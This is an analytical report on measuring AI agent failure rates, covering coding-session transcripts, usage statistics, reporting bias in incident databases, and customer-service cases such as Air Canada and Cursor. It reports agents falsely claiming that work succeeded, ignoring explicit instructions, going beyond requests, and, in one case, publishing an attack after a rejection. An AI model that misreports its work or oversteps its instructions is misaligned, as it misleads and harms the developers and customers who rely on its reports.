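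But a rejection does not always mean that the agent failed. According to Wang and colleagues, the volunteer in the OpenClaw case rejected the agent's code because an AI had written it. The agent's failure was the attack it published afterwards, which a count of rejected code would not include. Accepted code would also count as a success, even if the maintainers overlooked a fault in it.

### Failures in 20,574 coding sessions

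Transcripts record sessions as they happen, so they include problems that the developer never reported to anyone. Tang and colleagues counted a failure when the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. They used an AI model, GPT-5.4, to read each session, and it listed 29,896 such episodes. The model then checked each one against the transcript and kept 16,118. Two experts reviewed a random 200 of these and judged 93 per cent to be genuine.

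The episodes take seven main forms. One episode can have several, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent.

| Form of failure | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit instruction | 38.3% | Turning a small database change into a full migration |
| Misreading what the developer wanted | 27.0% | Building an endless scroll in place of numbered pages |
| Misreporting its own work | 22.6% | Claiming that a deployment had succeeded when it had not |
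| Writing faulty code | 17.8% | Introducing an error that makes tests fail |
| Misdiagnosing the problem | 11.6% | Blaming stored temporary files for a fault in one source file |
| Going beyond the request | 10.2% | Changing code when the developer had asked for an explanation |
| Running a command incorrectly | 2.9% | Using the wrong path to a file |

Developers can catch false reports from an agent that a customer might miss. When a coding agent wrongly claims that a feature works, the developer tries it, and the next message in the transcript is a complaint that it still fails. A customer who is wrongly told that the company has cancelled a subscription may not find out until the next bill.

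How closely developers work with the agent also seems to matter. Tang and colleagues found 0.132 episodes per user message in code editors, where people tend to follow the agent step by step, and 0.051 in command-line tools, where people hand over larger tasks. Among the episodes that damaged a system, 7.8 per cent of those from the command line affected something outside the project, such as a live service, compared with 1.6 per cent of those from editors. Developers may notice less when they delegate more, but the two groups also used different agents for different tasks, so the comparison can't show why the rates differ.

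The method misses any failure that the developer did not mention in the chat, including those the developer never noticed. Tang and colleagues point out that people tend to complain when an agent ignores an instruction or does too much, but may fix a minor coding error without mentioning it. Ignored instructions are therefore probably a smaller share of all failures than the table suggests.

The sessions also come from people who chose to publish their logs. Many of them are probably early adopters, and the data contain little from private projects or from inside companies.

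### Coding failures that stay private or hidden

The same sessions are good evidence that most coding failures never become public incidents. In 90.5 per cent of the episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust. Another 8.4 per cent caused damage that was easy to reverse, and just 11 episodes, or 0.07 per cent, caused damage that was hard to reverse. The last figure is uncertain because the model's severity ratings matched the experts' in only 64 per cent of a test sample. When the transcript showed that the problem was resolved, the agent had usually resolved it after the developer objected, and nobody else would know about that exchange unless someone published it.

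Developers also discard a good deal of what agents write. Tang and colleagues cite a study by Baumann and colleagues (2026) of about 6,000 command-line sessions, in which only 44 per cent of agent-written code remained in the developers' final saved versions. The rest surely included reasonable work that developers decided not to use, but it also included faulty code that was quicker to delete than to report.

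By comparison, Wang and colleagues had only 695 incidents for all kinds of agents over ten years. The 16,118 episodes come from only 1,639 software projects over about a year and a half. Most of these episodes were far too minor for an incident database, so the difference in counts doesn't measure under-reporting of serious harm. But it does mean that incident databases hold an unusual selection even of coding failures. Someone who knows coding agents from press reports would expect them to delete databases, whereas the developers in these sessions mostly complained about ignored instructions, misunderstandings and false claims of success.

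Some coding failures go unnoticed even by the developer. Lovable, like Replit, builds web applications from plain-language descriptions, and users of such services may not be able to judge the code. In 2025 an outside researcher found that many Lovable applications lacked working row-level security, the database rules that decide which records each visitor may see. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-23236* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of software weaknesses, reports more than 170 exposed applications. TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps* reports 170 out of 1,645, or about one in ten.

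An owner who tested a site by logging in and clicking around could easily have missed the fault. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025), which sets out the original findings, describes a later check of one site that a Lovable employee maintained. The protection seemed to work for visitors who had logged in, but when the researcher removed the login information from a request, the database allowed anyone to read its contents and add to them.

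A second Lovable case came to light in February 2026, when the entrepreneur Taimur Khan examined an education application that the company had featured on its site. He found 16 weaknesses, the worst of which was an inverted access check that let in anonymous visitors and blocked logged-in users. According to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*, the application had received more than 100,000 views. It exposed over 18,000 user records.

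Wang and colleagues write that the inverted check shipped in more than 170 applications, which appears to combine the two cases. TechRadar and The Next Web both place it in a single application, and Positive Technologies lists the two exposures separately. Used as evidence, the combined version would mislead, because it suggests that the agent repeated one striking mistake 170 times, when the more common fault was less conspicuous and probably easier to overlook.

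Both cases show that coding failures can stay hidden, but they also show another reason such failures become public. The applications were on the public web, where an outsider could test them without permission. The script behind the first discovery read only the applications' home pages and did not try to get past a login. An outsider could not check a company's refund decisions this way.

Outsiders' findings can still go unconfirmed for lack of evidence. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports Red Access's claim that applications built with Lovable and a similar service, Base44, were exposing data. Both companies complained that they had not received the web addresses they needed to investigate. Base44 added that the owners of two of the applications had deliberately made them public.

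## Adjusting the counts for use and for reporting

Coding agents may also fill much of the record because people use them so much. To adjust for this, the manager needs to know what share of all agent use is coding. Published figures that approximate this share range from about a sixth to more than nine tenths, and much of the difference comes from the units in which they count use.

### Measuring how much people use each kind of agent

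In a much-quoted February 2026 study of agents' autonomy, Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, through which other companies build products on its Claude models. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. Customer service, sales, finance, business intelligence and e-commerce each made up no more than a few per cent.

Anthropic warns that a sample of calls gives extra weight to work with many steps, such as editing files repeatedly. If coding made up half of the calls, and a typical coding task took 40 calls while other tasks took 4, only one task in eleven would be coding. Anthropic had no reliable way to group the calls into sessions, so it could not give the share of tasks. Some of the calls may also have come from tests rather than real work.

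A count of "tasks" can actually be a count of calls. Claude Code splits coding work into small API calls, and the March edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, labels these calls as separate tasks (Anthropic, 2026).

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) compares figures from several services by sorting activity into occupations. The closest category to coding is "computer and mathematical" work, which also covers jobs such as IT support and statistics.

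| Service | Unit of use | Period | Computer and mathematical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, which gives developers access to models from many companies | Tokens, the short pieces of text that models process | May to November 2025 | 58.0% |
| Anthropic's API | API use | November 2025 | 51.7% |
| Comet, a browsing agent from Perplexity | Queries | July to October 2025 | 30.4% |
| Comet | Users | July to October 2025 | 28.8% |
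| Public tools for agents | Downloads | November 2024 to February 2026 | 92.0% |
| Public tools for agents | Tools published | November 2024 to February 2026 | 65.8% |

The last two rows come from Stein's collection of 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents. The download figure is the highest in the table and probably the least suitable as a measure of use. An agent may call a downloaded tool thousands of times or never. The count also leaves out tools that run on a remote server and need no download. Stein checked the figure against Smithery, a directory that records how often people use the tools it lists. IT tools made up 90 per cent of the downloads but 80 per cent of the uses on Smithery.

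In the Comet rows, about three in ten queries concerned computing, even though Comet is a browsing agent. A share of computing work is therefore not the same as a share of coding agents.

Counting users can give a very different result from counting output. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at OpenAI, used the company's data to compare the use of Codex and ChatGPT. Of the people with personal accounts who had used either product in the previous 28 days, fewer than 1 per cent had used Codex, but it produced 16.5 per cent of the output tokens. In business accounts, 17.3 per cent of users had used Codex, and it produced 63.3 per cent of the output tokens.

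These figures show that a small group of heavy users can account for much of an agent's work. They are not a comparison of coding agents with other agents, because some people use Codex to draft documents or analyse data, and ChatGPT can also act through tools. In one week of June 2026, the model called a tool in 60.3 per cent of exchanges with Codex and 21.9 per cent of those with ChatGPT.

Coding makes up a smaller share of use in products that people use for office work. Anthropic analyzed 1.2 million sessions from May 2026 with Cowork, its agent for office tasks. The Decoder reported that only a small part of them involved software development, because developers tended to use Claude Code instead. In the June edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) found that code and technical work made up about a sixth of conversations in Cowork and ordinary chat combined. That figure excludes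 Claude Code, and many of the chats involved no agent.

The June edition also shows how counting messages could mislead. In chat and Cowork, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post contained one message from the user. Counting messages would give the chat or Cowork conversation about 13 times the weight of the Claude Code session for a similar piece of writing.

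Surveys of businesses count departments or organisations instead. According to Zapier, a company that sells automation software, 49 per cent of customer support departments had deployed agents, compared with 47 per cent of operations departments and 35 per cent of engineering departments. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey, gives a different order. Respondents most often said their organisations were scaling up agents in IT, knowledge management and software engineering. About two in ten said their organisations were scaling up coding agents, and a similar share said so of AI agents in general.

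The two surveys used different questions, and Zapier has a commercial interest in the subject. Neither survey measures how much work the agents do, so a support department whose agent answers 10,000 customers a day counts the same as one that is still testing an agent. A count of people served would show the difference, but none of these sources gives one.

The manager should choose a unit that matches the failure she is worried about. She could count the requests that agents handle if she is worried about wrong answers to customers. Counting irreversible actions would be better if she is worried about deleted files or unwanted emails. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the tool calls in its sample were irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Customer-service agents could therefore make up a few per cent of all calls but a much larger share of the irreversible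 ones.

The use figures should also cover the same months as the incidents. According to Johnston and colleagues, the number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026, and grew fastest among non-developers. A share of use measured in autumn 2025 could therefore be badly out of date for incidents from summer 2026.

### Comparing the record with use

Once she has a share of use, the manager can compare it with coding agents' share of the record. The comparison rests on the relation introduced earlier:

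expected reports = use × failure rate × reporting probability

"Expected" means the average number over many hypothetical repeats of the same period, since the actual number varies by chance. Dividing the formula for coding agents by the formula for all other agents gives a relation between odds. The odds for coding agents are their share divided by the share of all other agents, so a share of 80 per cent means odds of 4.

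odds of coding in the record ÷ odds of coding in use = ratio of failure rates × ratio of reporting probabilities

Both ratios on the right divide the figure for coding agents by the figure for other agents. In an invented example, if coding agents made up 80 per cent of some record and 50 per cent of use, their odds would be 4 in the record (80 ÷ 20) and 1 in use (50 ÷ 50), so the product of the two ratios would be 4 ÷ 1, or 4. If they made up only 20 per cent of use, their odds in use would be 0.25 (20 ÷ 80) and the product would be 16. The last column of the table uses 50 per cent because it is nearer than 20 per cent to coding agents' share of the high-autonomy examples from Carnegie Mellon.

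| Coding's share of use | Odds in use | Product if coding is 80% of the record | Product if coding is 50% of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 30% | 0.43 | 9.3 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 16 | 4 |

A product above 1 means that the record over-represents coding agents for that unit of use. If coding agents made up 90 per cent of use when measured in some unit, the record would under-represent them even if they accounted for 80 per cent of the failures in it.

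The record cannot show how much of the product comes from each ratio. A product of 4 could mean that coding agents fail four times as often as other agents, or that they fail half as often and their failures are eight times as likely to become public. Kumar and colleagues say that their registry cannot provide failure rates because it has no figures for how much people use the agents in it.

If outside evidence provides an estimate of one ratio, dividing the product by that estimate gives the other. Even a rough range is useful. If the product is 4 and coding failures are 2 to 20 times as likely to become public, then coding agents fail 0.2 to 2 times as often as other agents.

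### How the safer agent can have more reports

The following invented case has equal use, so the difference in reports comes only from failure rates and reporting.

| | Coding agent | Customer-service agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Failure rate | 2% | 4% |
| Failures | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Chance that a failure reaches the record | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Expected reports | 20 | 2 |

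The coding agent fails half as often as the customer-service agent but has ten times as many reports, so it would seem ten times as likely to fail if judged by reports alone. The odds formula gives the same result, since a failure ratio of 0.5 times a reporting ratio of 20 is 10.

Small numbers of reports also vary a lot by chance. If failures become public independently of one another, an agent that averages two reports a year has a 14 per cent chance of having none in a given year and a 5 per cent chance of having five or more. A rise from two reports one year to five the next is therefore weak evidence that the agent has got worse.

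### What a lack of reports proves

A vendor may tell the manager that nobody has reported a serious failure of its customer-service agent. Whether this should reassure her depends on how many reports she would expect if the agent were bad. Suppose the agent has handled 200,000 tasks and 1 in 20,000 of its failures becomes public. If reports are independent, the chance of no reports is about e^(−expected reports), where e is roughly 2.718.

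| Failure rate | Failures | Expected reports | Chance of no reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 20,000 | 1 | 0.37 |

An agent that fails one task in ten would still have more than a one-in-three chance of having no public reports of failure. If the manager had thought the two failure rates equally likely, the lack of reports should raise her confidence in the lower one from 50 to about 71 per cent. That is some evidence in the agent's favour, but not much to rely on when customers' money is involved.

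The agent would need far more use before she could rule out a bad agent from a lack of reports. If it fails on 10 per cent of tasks, the chance of no reports falls to 5 per cent only after 600,000 tasks. Ruling out a 1 per cent failure rate with the same confidence would take 6 million tasks.

The same lack of public reports would be much stronger evidence of a low failure rate for a coding agent if 1 in 1,000 of its failures became public. An agent that failed 10 per cent of 200,000 tasks would then produce 20 public reports on average, and the chance of seeing none would be about two in a billion. If it failed 1 per cent of those tasks, the chance would be 14 per cent.

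Uncertainty about reporting weakens the evidence further. Perhaps there is an even chance that customers cannot tell they are dealing with an agent. None of its failures would then reach the record, whereas 1 in 10,000 would if customers could tell. The average reporting rate is still 1 in 20,000, but an agent that fails 10 per cent of the time now has a 57 per cent chance of a clean record, up from 37 per cent.

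### When worse failures are more likely to become public

The formula has so far used a single reporting probability for each kind of agent. But a deleted database is more likely to become public than a badly named file, so the formula should be calculated separately for each level of severity and the results added. In the next invented case, two agents each have 10,000 failures with the same mix of severity.

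| Severity | Failures of each agent | Coding: chance of a report | Coding: expected reports | Customer service: chance of a report | Customer service: expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 9,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 |
| Moderate | 900 | 1 in 100 | 9 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.9 |
| Severe | 100 | 1 in 10 | 10 | 1 in 20 | 5 |
| All | 10,000 | | 28 | | 6.8 |

The two agents fail in the same way, and only 1 per cent of the failures are severe. But severe failures make up 36 per cent of the coding reports and 74 per cent of the customer-service reports. Because most of the customer-service agent's smaller failures are missing from the record, a reader would wrongly conclude that it fails rarely but badly, while the coding agent has a wider range of problems.

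The total numbers of reports differ by a factor of about four, while reports of severe failures differ by a factor of two. If severe failures of every kind are fairly likely to become public, comparing only those will be less misleading. This comparison works only for harm people can recognise as severe. An agent that underpays 5,000 customers by a few pounds each does serious damage overall, but each customer notices a small mistake or none.

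Real collections fit this pattern. Of the 92 failures without an attacker in the Agent Incident Registry, 87 involved actual harm, although the registry also accepts near misses. In about nine out of ten of the failures that Tang and colleagues found in coding transcripts, the developer lost only effort or trust. The two collections define harm differently and cover different agents, so we can't calculate a reporting probability from these figures. But we would expect a gap this large if minor failures seldom became public.

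The way cases become public can also create a false link between harm and some feature of an agent. Kumar and colleagues compared levels of autonomy in the 336 records where a generative AI system had itself acted. Actual harm occurred in 8 per cent of the records for systems that needed a person's approval, 24 per cent of those for partly autonomous systems and 54 per cent of those for fully autonomous ones. Autonomy may make agents more harmful, but Kumar and colleagues do not treat these figures as showing that it does, because the groups contained different kinds of records. The records for approval-based systems included only one attack seen in real use and one failure without an attacker, while those for fully autonomous systems included 33 such events. Most of the other records were researchers' findings and demonstrations, which rarely involve actual harm.

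### Estimating how many failures go unreported

Other fields have the same problem and often solve part of it with a second source. Pilots' voluntary reports to NASA cannot show how often problems occur, but airlines can also examine the data that aircraft record on routine flights. If the recordings showed 200 unsafe runway approaches and pilots had reported 20 of them, the reporting probability for that event would be 10 per cent.

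Researchers have studied drug reactions in a similar way. Doctors and patients voluntarily report suspected reactions to regulators. A researcher can find out how many cases these reports miss by searching hospital records for a known reaction and checking which cases were reported.

The equivalent for agents is a company's own log. A company could search its refund records for payments that broke its policy, trace them to the agent, and check how many led to a complaint and how many to a public post. It would need a rule for deciding which payments were wrong and logs that link each payment to the agent's conversation. For coding agents, researchers could start with the failures in published transcripts and look for matching reports on issue trackers. Developers who publish their transcripts may be more willing than others to report failures, so the share reported could be higher than for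 developers in general.

When there is no second source, duplicate reports can sometimes substitute for one. City governments get several complaints about some faults and none about others, and researchers have used the pattern of duplicates to estimate how readily residents report. Suppose 350 potholes in the town's business district drew exactly one report and 120 drew exactly two. If residents report independently and every pothole is equally likely to attract a report, the average number of reports per pothole, including potholes with none, is 2 × 120 / 350, or about 0.69. The share with at least one report is then 1 − e^(−0.69), or about half, so the town should expect roughly as many unreported potholes as reported ones.

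The method becomes unreliable when duplicate reports are rare. If 49 potholes in the residential district had one report each and one had two, the estimated total would be about 1,250. If two of those 50 potholes had two reports instead, the estimate would fall to about 630.

This method could work for agent failures that many people encounter separately, such as a faulty update to a coding tool or a wrong policy that a support agent gives to thousands of customers. It requires the original reports, with dates and enough detail to match them. Reposts don't count because they react to an earlier report. For example, the 112 posts on X about the deleted Gmail messages do not mean 112 people discovered the failure independently. The method cannot help with a mistake in one customer's account, which only that customer is likely to report.

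A related method estimates the total number of incidents from the overlap between two lists. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, AIAAIC's 20 incidents with "agent" in the title included six of the AI Incident Database's 16, or 38 per cent. If AIAAIC included the same share of all such incidents, the total would be about 53, compared with 30 in the two databases combined.

That estimate is very rough. Both databases rely heavily on the press, so a famous case is likely to appear in both, which makes the estimate too low. Differences in how editors word their titles may have hidden some matches, which would make it too high. The method also estimates only the number of incidents that had some chance of entering these databases. As Kumar and colleagues point out about their own registry, duplicates cannot reveal how many events nobody disclosed.

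Drug-safety researchers also use a method that doesn't require usage figures, though it answers a narrower question. They check whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug, compared with reports about other drugs. For example, if 60 of 200 coding-agent reports and 12 of 20 office-agent reports concerned deleted data, the odds that a report concerned deletion would be 0.43 for coding agents and 1.5 for office agents, or about 3.5 times as high for office agents.

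That figure doesn't depend on how much people use each kind of agent, or on a general tendency to report coding failures, provided that tendency applies equally to deletions and to other failures. The method needs only a collection with consistent labels. It can suggest what an office agent's failures tend to look like, but not how often they happen.

Changes in disclosure rules can also affect reporting. Kumar and colleagues cite VCDB, a public collection of security breaches, which carries a warning that legal requirements skew its sources. An industry that must disclose its breaches will seem to have more of them than one that doesn't have to. If a law required companies to disclose failures of customer-service agents, recorded failures would probably rise sharply even if the agents had not changed.

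### Setting limits when the figures are uncertain

Checking a random sample of an agent's runs would measure its failure rate without relying on reports. Until then, the manager can work out the range of failure rates consistent with the information she has.

Suppose coding agents account for 80 per cent of the failures in a collection and between 20 and 50 per cent of use. They then have between 4 and 16 times as many recorded failures per unit of use as other agents. If their failures are also between 5 and 50 times as likely to become public, the ratio of actual failure rates is between 0.08 (4 ÷ 50) and 3.2 (16 ÷ 5). Coding agents might fail about a twelfth as often as other agents, or about three times as often. Because the range includes 1, a reader cannot tell which kind fails more.

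Better information about use alone would still leave a wide range. If she learned that coding was exactly 50 per cent of use, the range would run from 0.08 to 0.8, meaning that coding agents fail between 20 and 92 per cent less often than other agents. If company logs also showed that coding failures were 10 to 20 times as likely as other failures to become public, the range would narrow to between 0.2 and 0.4. Other agents would then fail two and a half to five times as often as coding agents, even though coding agents made up four fifths of the recorded failures.

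## Finding the failures of customer-service agents

A customer who contacts a company's support desk doesn't choose the agent that answers her, and she may not know that it is an AI. She can recognise a wrong answer only if she knows the correct policy, which is often what she was asking about. The company has the transcript but may never compare it with what happened to her account. It is therefore hard for these failures to pass all five stages between a mistake and the public record.

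*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes software engineering as an exception among the fields where agents work, because programs can check the output and errors surface quickly. A company could also use programs to check many of its support agent's refunds, but a customer usually can't.

A mistake is also more likely to come to light when the agent wrongly promises something than when it wrongly refuses it. Suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days. If its agent promises a refund on day 40, the customer sends the goods back, the shop refuses to pay, and she has a written promise that contradicts the refusal. If the agent refuses a refund on day 20, she may keep the goods and never learn of the mistake, so the shop has no complaint to investigate.

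| Failure | When the customer is likely to notice | What tends to keep it private |
|---|---|---|
| Rude or absurd reply | At once | Very little, since a screenshot tells the whole story |
| False promise | When the company refuses to keep it | The company pays or settles |
| Wrong refusal | Only if she knows or looks up the policy | She accepts the answer |
| Account change never made | At the next bill or delivery | It looks like an ordinary billing error |
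| Failed transfer to a person | At once | It seems too common to be worth reporting |

### Which failures reach the databases

If this reasoning is right, incident databases should contain many quotable replies but few wrong refusals, missing account changes or failed transfers. The entries only partly fit this pattern.

The best-known quotable reply came from the parcel company DPD in January 2024. According to Fortune (2024), DPD's chatbot could not connect Ashley Beauchamp, a London musician, with a person. He then asked it for a joke, and it was soon calling itself useless and DPD the worst delivery firm in the world. He posted the exchange on X. The OECD's *DPD AI Chatbot Disabled After Swearing and Criticism* (2024) attributes the chatbot's behavior to a system update and lists psychological and reputational harm. The AI Incident Database files the case under exposure to toxic content.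 Beauchamp's frustration began with the failed transfer, but someone using those labels to search for failed transfers would miss this case. He might never have posted about the failed transfer if the chatbot had stayed polite.

A chatbot at the bank Virgin Money also drew wide attention on social media in January 2025 for reprimanding a customer who used the word "Virgin", according to CX Today's *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out*.

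The public record sometimes includes less quotable failures. In July 2024 PayPal's assistant greeted a user by telling her that her payment of $23.64 had been declined. She could find no such payment in her account history. The assistant gave her a general link about declined payments but no details of this one, so she had to telephone staff. The AI Incident Database's *Erroneous Declined Transaction Notification by PayPal AI Assistant* rests on a single report, the database's *How not to use generative AI* (2024), which is a copy of the user's own blog post. She noticed the error because she checked her history, and she had a website where she could publish it. Most PayPal customers could check their history too, but they would have no reason to publish what they found.

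Wrong refusals can become public in the same way. That Privacy Guy's *Bolt's ChatBot Runs Amok*, a post on a privacy blog, alleges that the delivery company Bolt's support chatbot acknowledged that a food item was missing and then refused a refund twice. The chatbot changed personas between the refusals, which made the second one look like a human review. This is one party's account, and the writer had a professional interest in automated decisions that few delivery customers share.

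Failed transfers appear in the OECD's entry *AI Chatbots Posing as Humans Frustrate Consumers* (2024), which describes chatbots that imitate human staff and make it harder to reach real people. An AI system wrote the summary, which describes consumers' experience in general, so this one entry covers an unknown number of failures at several firms.

The Carnegie Mellon collection contains few obvious examples. Wang and colleagues assigned 42 of their 695 incidents to "intervention or handoff failure", a category that includes failed transfers to a person. The cases they describe concern people trying to stop or correct an agent, such as Replika users who rejected the companion chatbot's sexual advances. None is about a customer who couldn't reach a company's staff. Wang and colleagues assigned 152 incidents to a category for errors that nobody noticed before they affected later actions or people.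 Somebody must have noticed these errors eventually, since they are in a database. Wang and colleagues warn that it rarely includes failures that organisations catch internally or that nobody notices.

None of the entries above concerns an account change that an agent confirmed but never made, but there are too few of them to establish proportions. To do that, someone would have to draw a random sample of customer-service entries, read the full reports and not only the labels, and sort them into the table's five rows.

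### Air Canada and the bereavement fare

The Air Canada case shows how much can become public when a customer has a reason to pursue a complaint about a false promise. The facts below come from *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a ruling by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to another page of the website, where Air Canada ruled out applications after travel.

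Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and, five days later, a return ticket for $845.38 (all amounts are in Canadian dollars). An Air Canada employee had said by telephone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned when to apply. Moffatt applied on 17 November, well within the 90 days, and exchanged emails with the airline for part of the winter.

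In February 2023 Moffatt sent Air Canada a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. A representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link to the correct page, and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still did not pay the refund, but offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

Air Canada argued to the tribunal that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and customers had no reason to trust one part of it more than another. He found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, a lack of reasonable care in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss.

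On 14 February 2024, fifteen months after the conversation, he ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02. Of that, $650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and fees. The fares and charges set out in the decision give damages of $670.88, so two addition errors seem to have cost Moffatt $20. If an error of that size can get into a published ruling, it is easier to believe that customers overlook small errors in their refunds.

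Moffatt had unusually good evidence: a screenshot of the chatbot's promise, a refused application that showed the promise was false, and an email from the airline confirming that the chatbot was at fault. Press reports listed by the AI Incident Database then brought the ruling to a much wider audience. If the chatbot had wrongly said that no bereavement fare existed, Moffatt would probably not have applied for one or disputed anything.

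Even so, the case leaves out a lot that a buyer would want to know. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of system the chatbot was, and *A Word of Caution*, by the law firm McMillan, points out that the decision does not make clear whether the chatbot used AI at all. The conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about today's agents. The chatbot only answered a question, which would not count as agent behaviour under a strict definition. The decision also does not include how many other passengers received the same answer, which only Air Canada could have looked up.

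### Cursor's "Sam" and the one-device policy

The policy that Cursor's support agent "Sam" invented came to light in April 2025, after users found that switching between devices logged them out. When one of them wrote to customer support, "Sam" replied by email that Cursor was designed to work with one device per subscription as a security feature, according to eWeek.

According to *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025), a user posted about the logouts and the reply on Hacker News and Reddit, two discussion sites popular with developers. The news spread quickly, and other users reported cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, then wrote on Reddit that the reply was wrong and had come from a "front-line AI support bot".

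In his post, reproduced in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, Truell said the company had recently changed how it secured login sessions and was investigating whether this had caused the logouts. He also said users could see their active sessions in Cursor's settings. He later apologised on Hacker News too, and the company began to label AI replies.

The case is well known but thinly documented. The AI Incident Database's *Anysphere AI Support Bot for Cursor Reportedly Invents Login Policy* has three reports, all from the press. It dates the incident to 19 April, the date of Goldman's article, but she places the events earlier that week. The Reddit post that quoted the email has since disappeared. Nobody outside the company knows how many customers received the false policy or what else "Sam" got wrong.

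Goldman's article also includes a complaint from Melanie Warrick, who co-founded a healthcare company. She said Cursor's support had sent the same stock reply several times without fixing a persistent error, and she stopped using the affected feature. She thought the replies were probably written by AI but couldn't be sure. They weren't funny or outrageous, and they would probably never have become public if Goldman hadn't already been writing about "Sam".

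Cursor's customers were well placed to expose the invented policy. Many worked on several machines, so they knew the supposed rule was new, and they already read the forums where others were complaining. If an insurer's agent told policyholders that their cover applied to only one driver, a policyholder might believe it and pay for a second policy. She probably wouldn't know any of the insurer's other customers or have a forum where its founder would reply. This suggests that the same error would be less likely to become public at a firm whose customers are not developers.

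How many people receive a false answer matters too. In an invented example, suppose each developer who receives one has a 1 per cent chance of making it public, and each customer of an ordinary firm has a 0.1 per cent chance. If customers act independently, the chance that at least one person publishes the error is as follows:

| Customers who receive the false answer | Developers | Other customers |
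|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |
| 5,000 | Almost 100% | 99% |

The type of customer greatly affects whether a failure becomes public when it reaches 200 people, but hardly matters when it reaches 5,000. An invented policy that an agent repeats to everyone may therefore become public even at a firm with quiet customers. A mistake in one person's account probably won't, whichever type of customer the firm has.

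One case can't show how much the customers' profession affects whether an agent's error is exposed, because Cursor was unusual in other ways. It was one of the most talked-about young companies in the industry, the login bug affected many people at about the same time, and the agent sent its answer in writing. Any of these could have done more to expose the error than the customers' profession did. Moffatt exposed a false policy without a crowd of developers. We also know about "Sam" only because the error became public, and other software companies may have had similar errors that did not. To measure the effect of profession, someone would have to compare logs with public reports at several firms, some with developers as customers and some without.

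### Tribunals and complaint data

Court and tribunal decisions are the most useful public source on a single failure, because both sides can submit evidence and an independent person weighs it. But they cover few failures. Moffatt had about $880 at stake and had to pay $125 in fees before winning the fees back. Someone who has lost $15 on a missing meal is unlikely to file a claim, and a company that expects to lose can settle before there is a decision.

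Legal claims also bring more false promises to light than wrong refusals. A customer who relied on a promise can show a screenshot of it, while one who accepted a refusal has to discover the real policy before she knows she has a claim. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a law journal article, discusses a British shop that cancelled an order after its chatbot had offered an 80 per cent discount. It argues that courts should hold companies to such promises under the existing doctrine of apparent authority, which binds a business to what its representative seems entitled to agree to. The story comes from a post on a legal-advice forum, and no tribunal has examined it as one examined Moffatt's. If courts accepted the argument, they would probably see more cases about false promises, but cases about wrong refusals would still be rare.

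Regulators' complaint data cover many more people. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) examined the difficulties that bank customers had with chatbots and found that the ten largest commercial banks all used them. It estimated that about 37 per cent of the US population had dealt with a bank's chatbot in 2022. This estimate counts people served, which most data on agent use do not. However, it includes simple chatbots that follow a script and predates most of the agents now on sale.

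Customers who don't know that an agent handled their request can't mention it in a complaint, so a search for "AI" will miss many relevant complaints. It works better to search for the symptoms customers describe, such as being unable to reach a person, getting the same reply repeatedly, or finding that a promised change never happened. These searches also pick up mistakes by human staff.

A comparison over time can partly separate the two. If such complaints about one bank doubled in the three months after it introduced an agent, while those about a similar bank stayed level, the agent would be a likely cause. But if the bank also cut its telephone staff in the month it introduced the agent, the rise could have come from the shortage of people rather than the agent's answers.

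### Surveys and reversed deployments

Surveys reach customers who had a bad experience and told nobody. In October 2025 Qualtrics, a company that sells survey software, published a survey of more than 20,000 consumers in 14 countries. Nearly one in five who had used AI for customer service said they got no benefit from it, almost four times the rate for AI use in general.

The survey is better evidence about satisfaction than about error, because a customer may get no benefit from an agent that correctly refuses her a refund, or may be delighted with a false answer. People also have to know that they used AI to answer the survey, which is harder when chatbots pose as staff. Questions about outcomes would help, such as whether the company did what the agent said it would and whether the customer had to contact it again.

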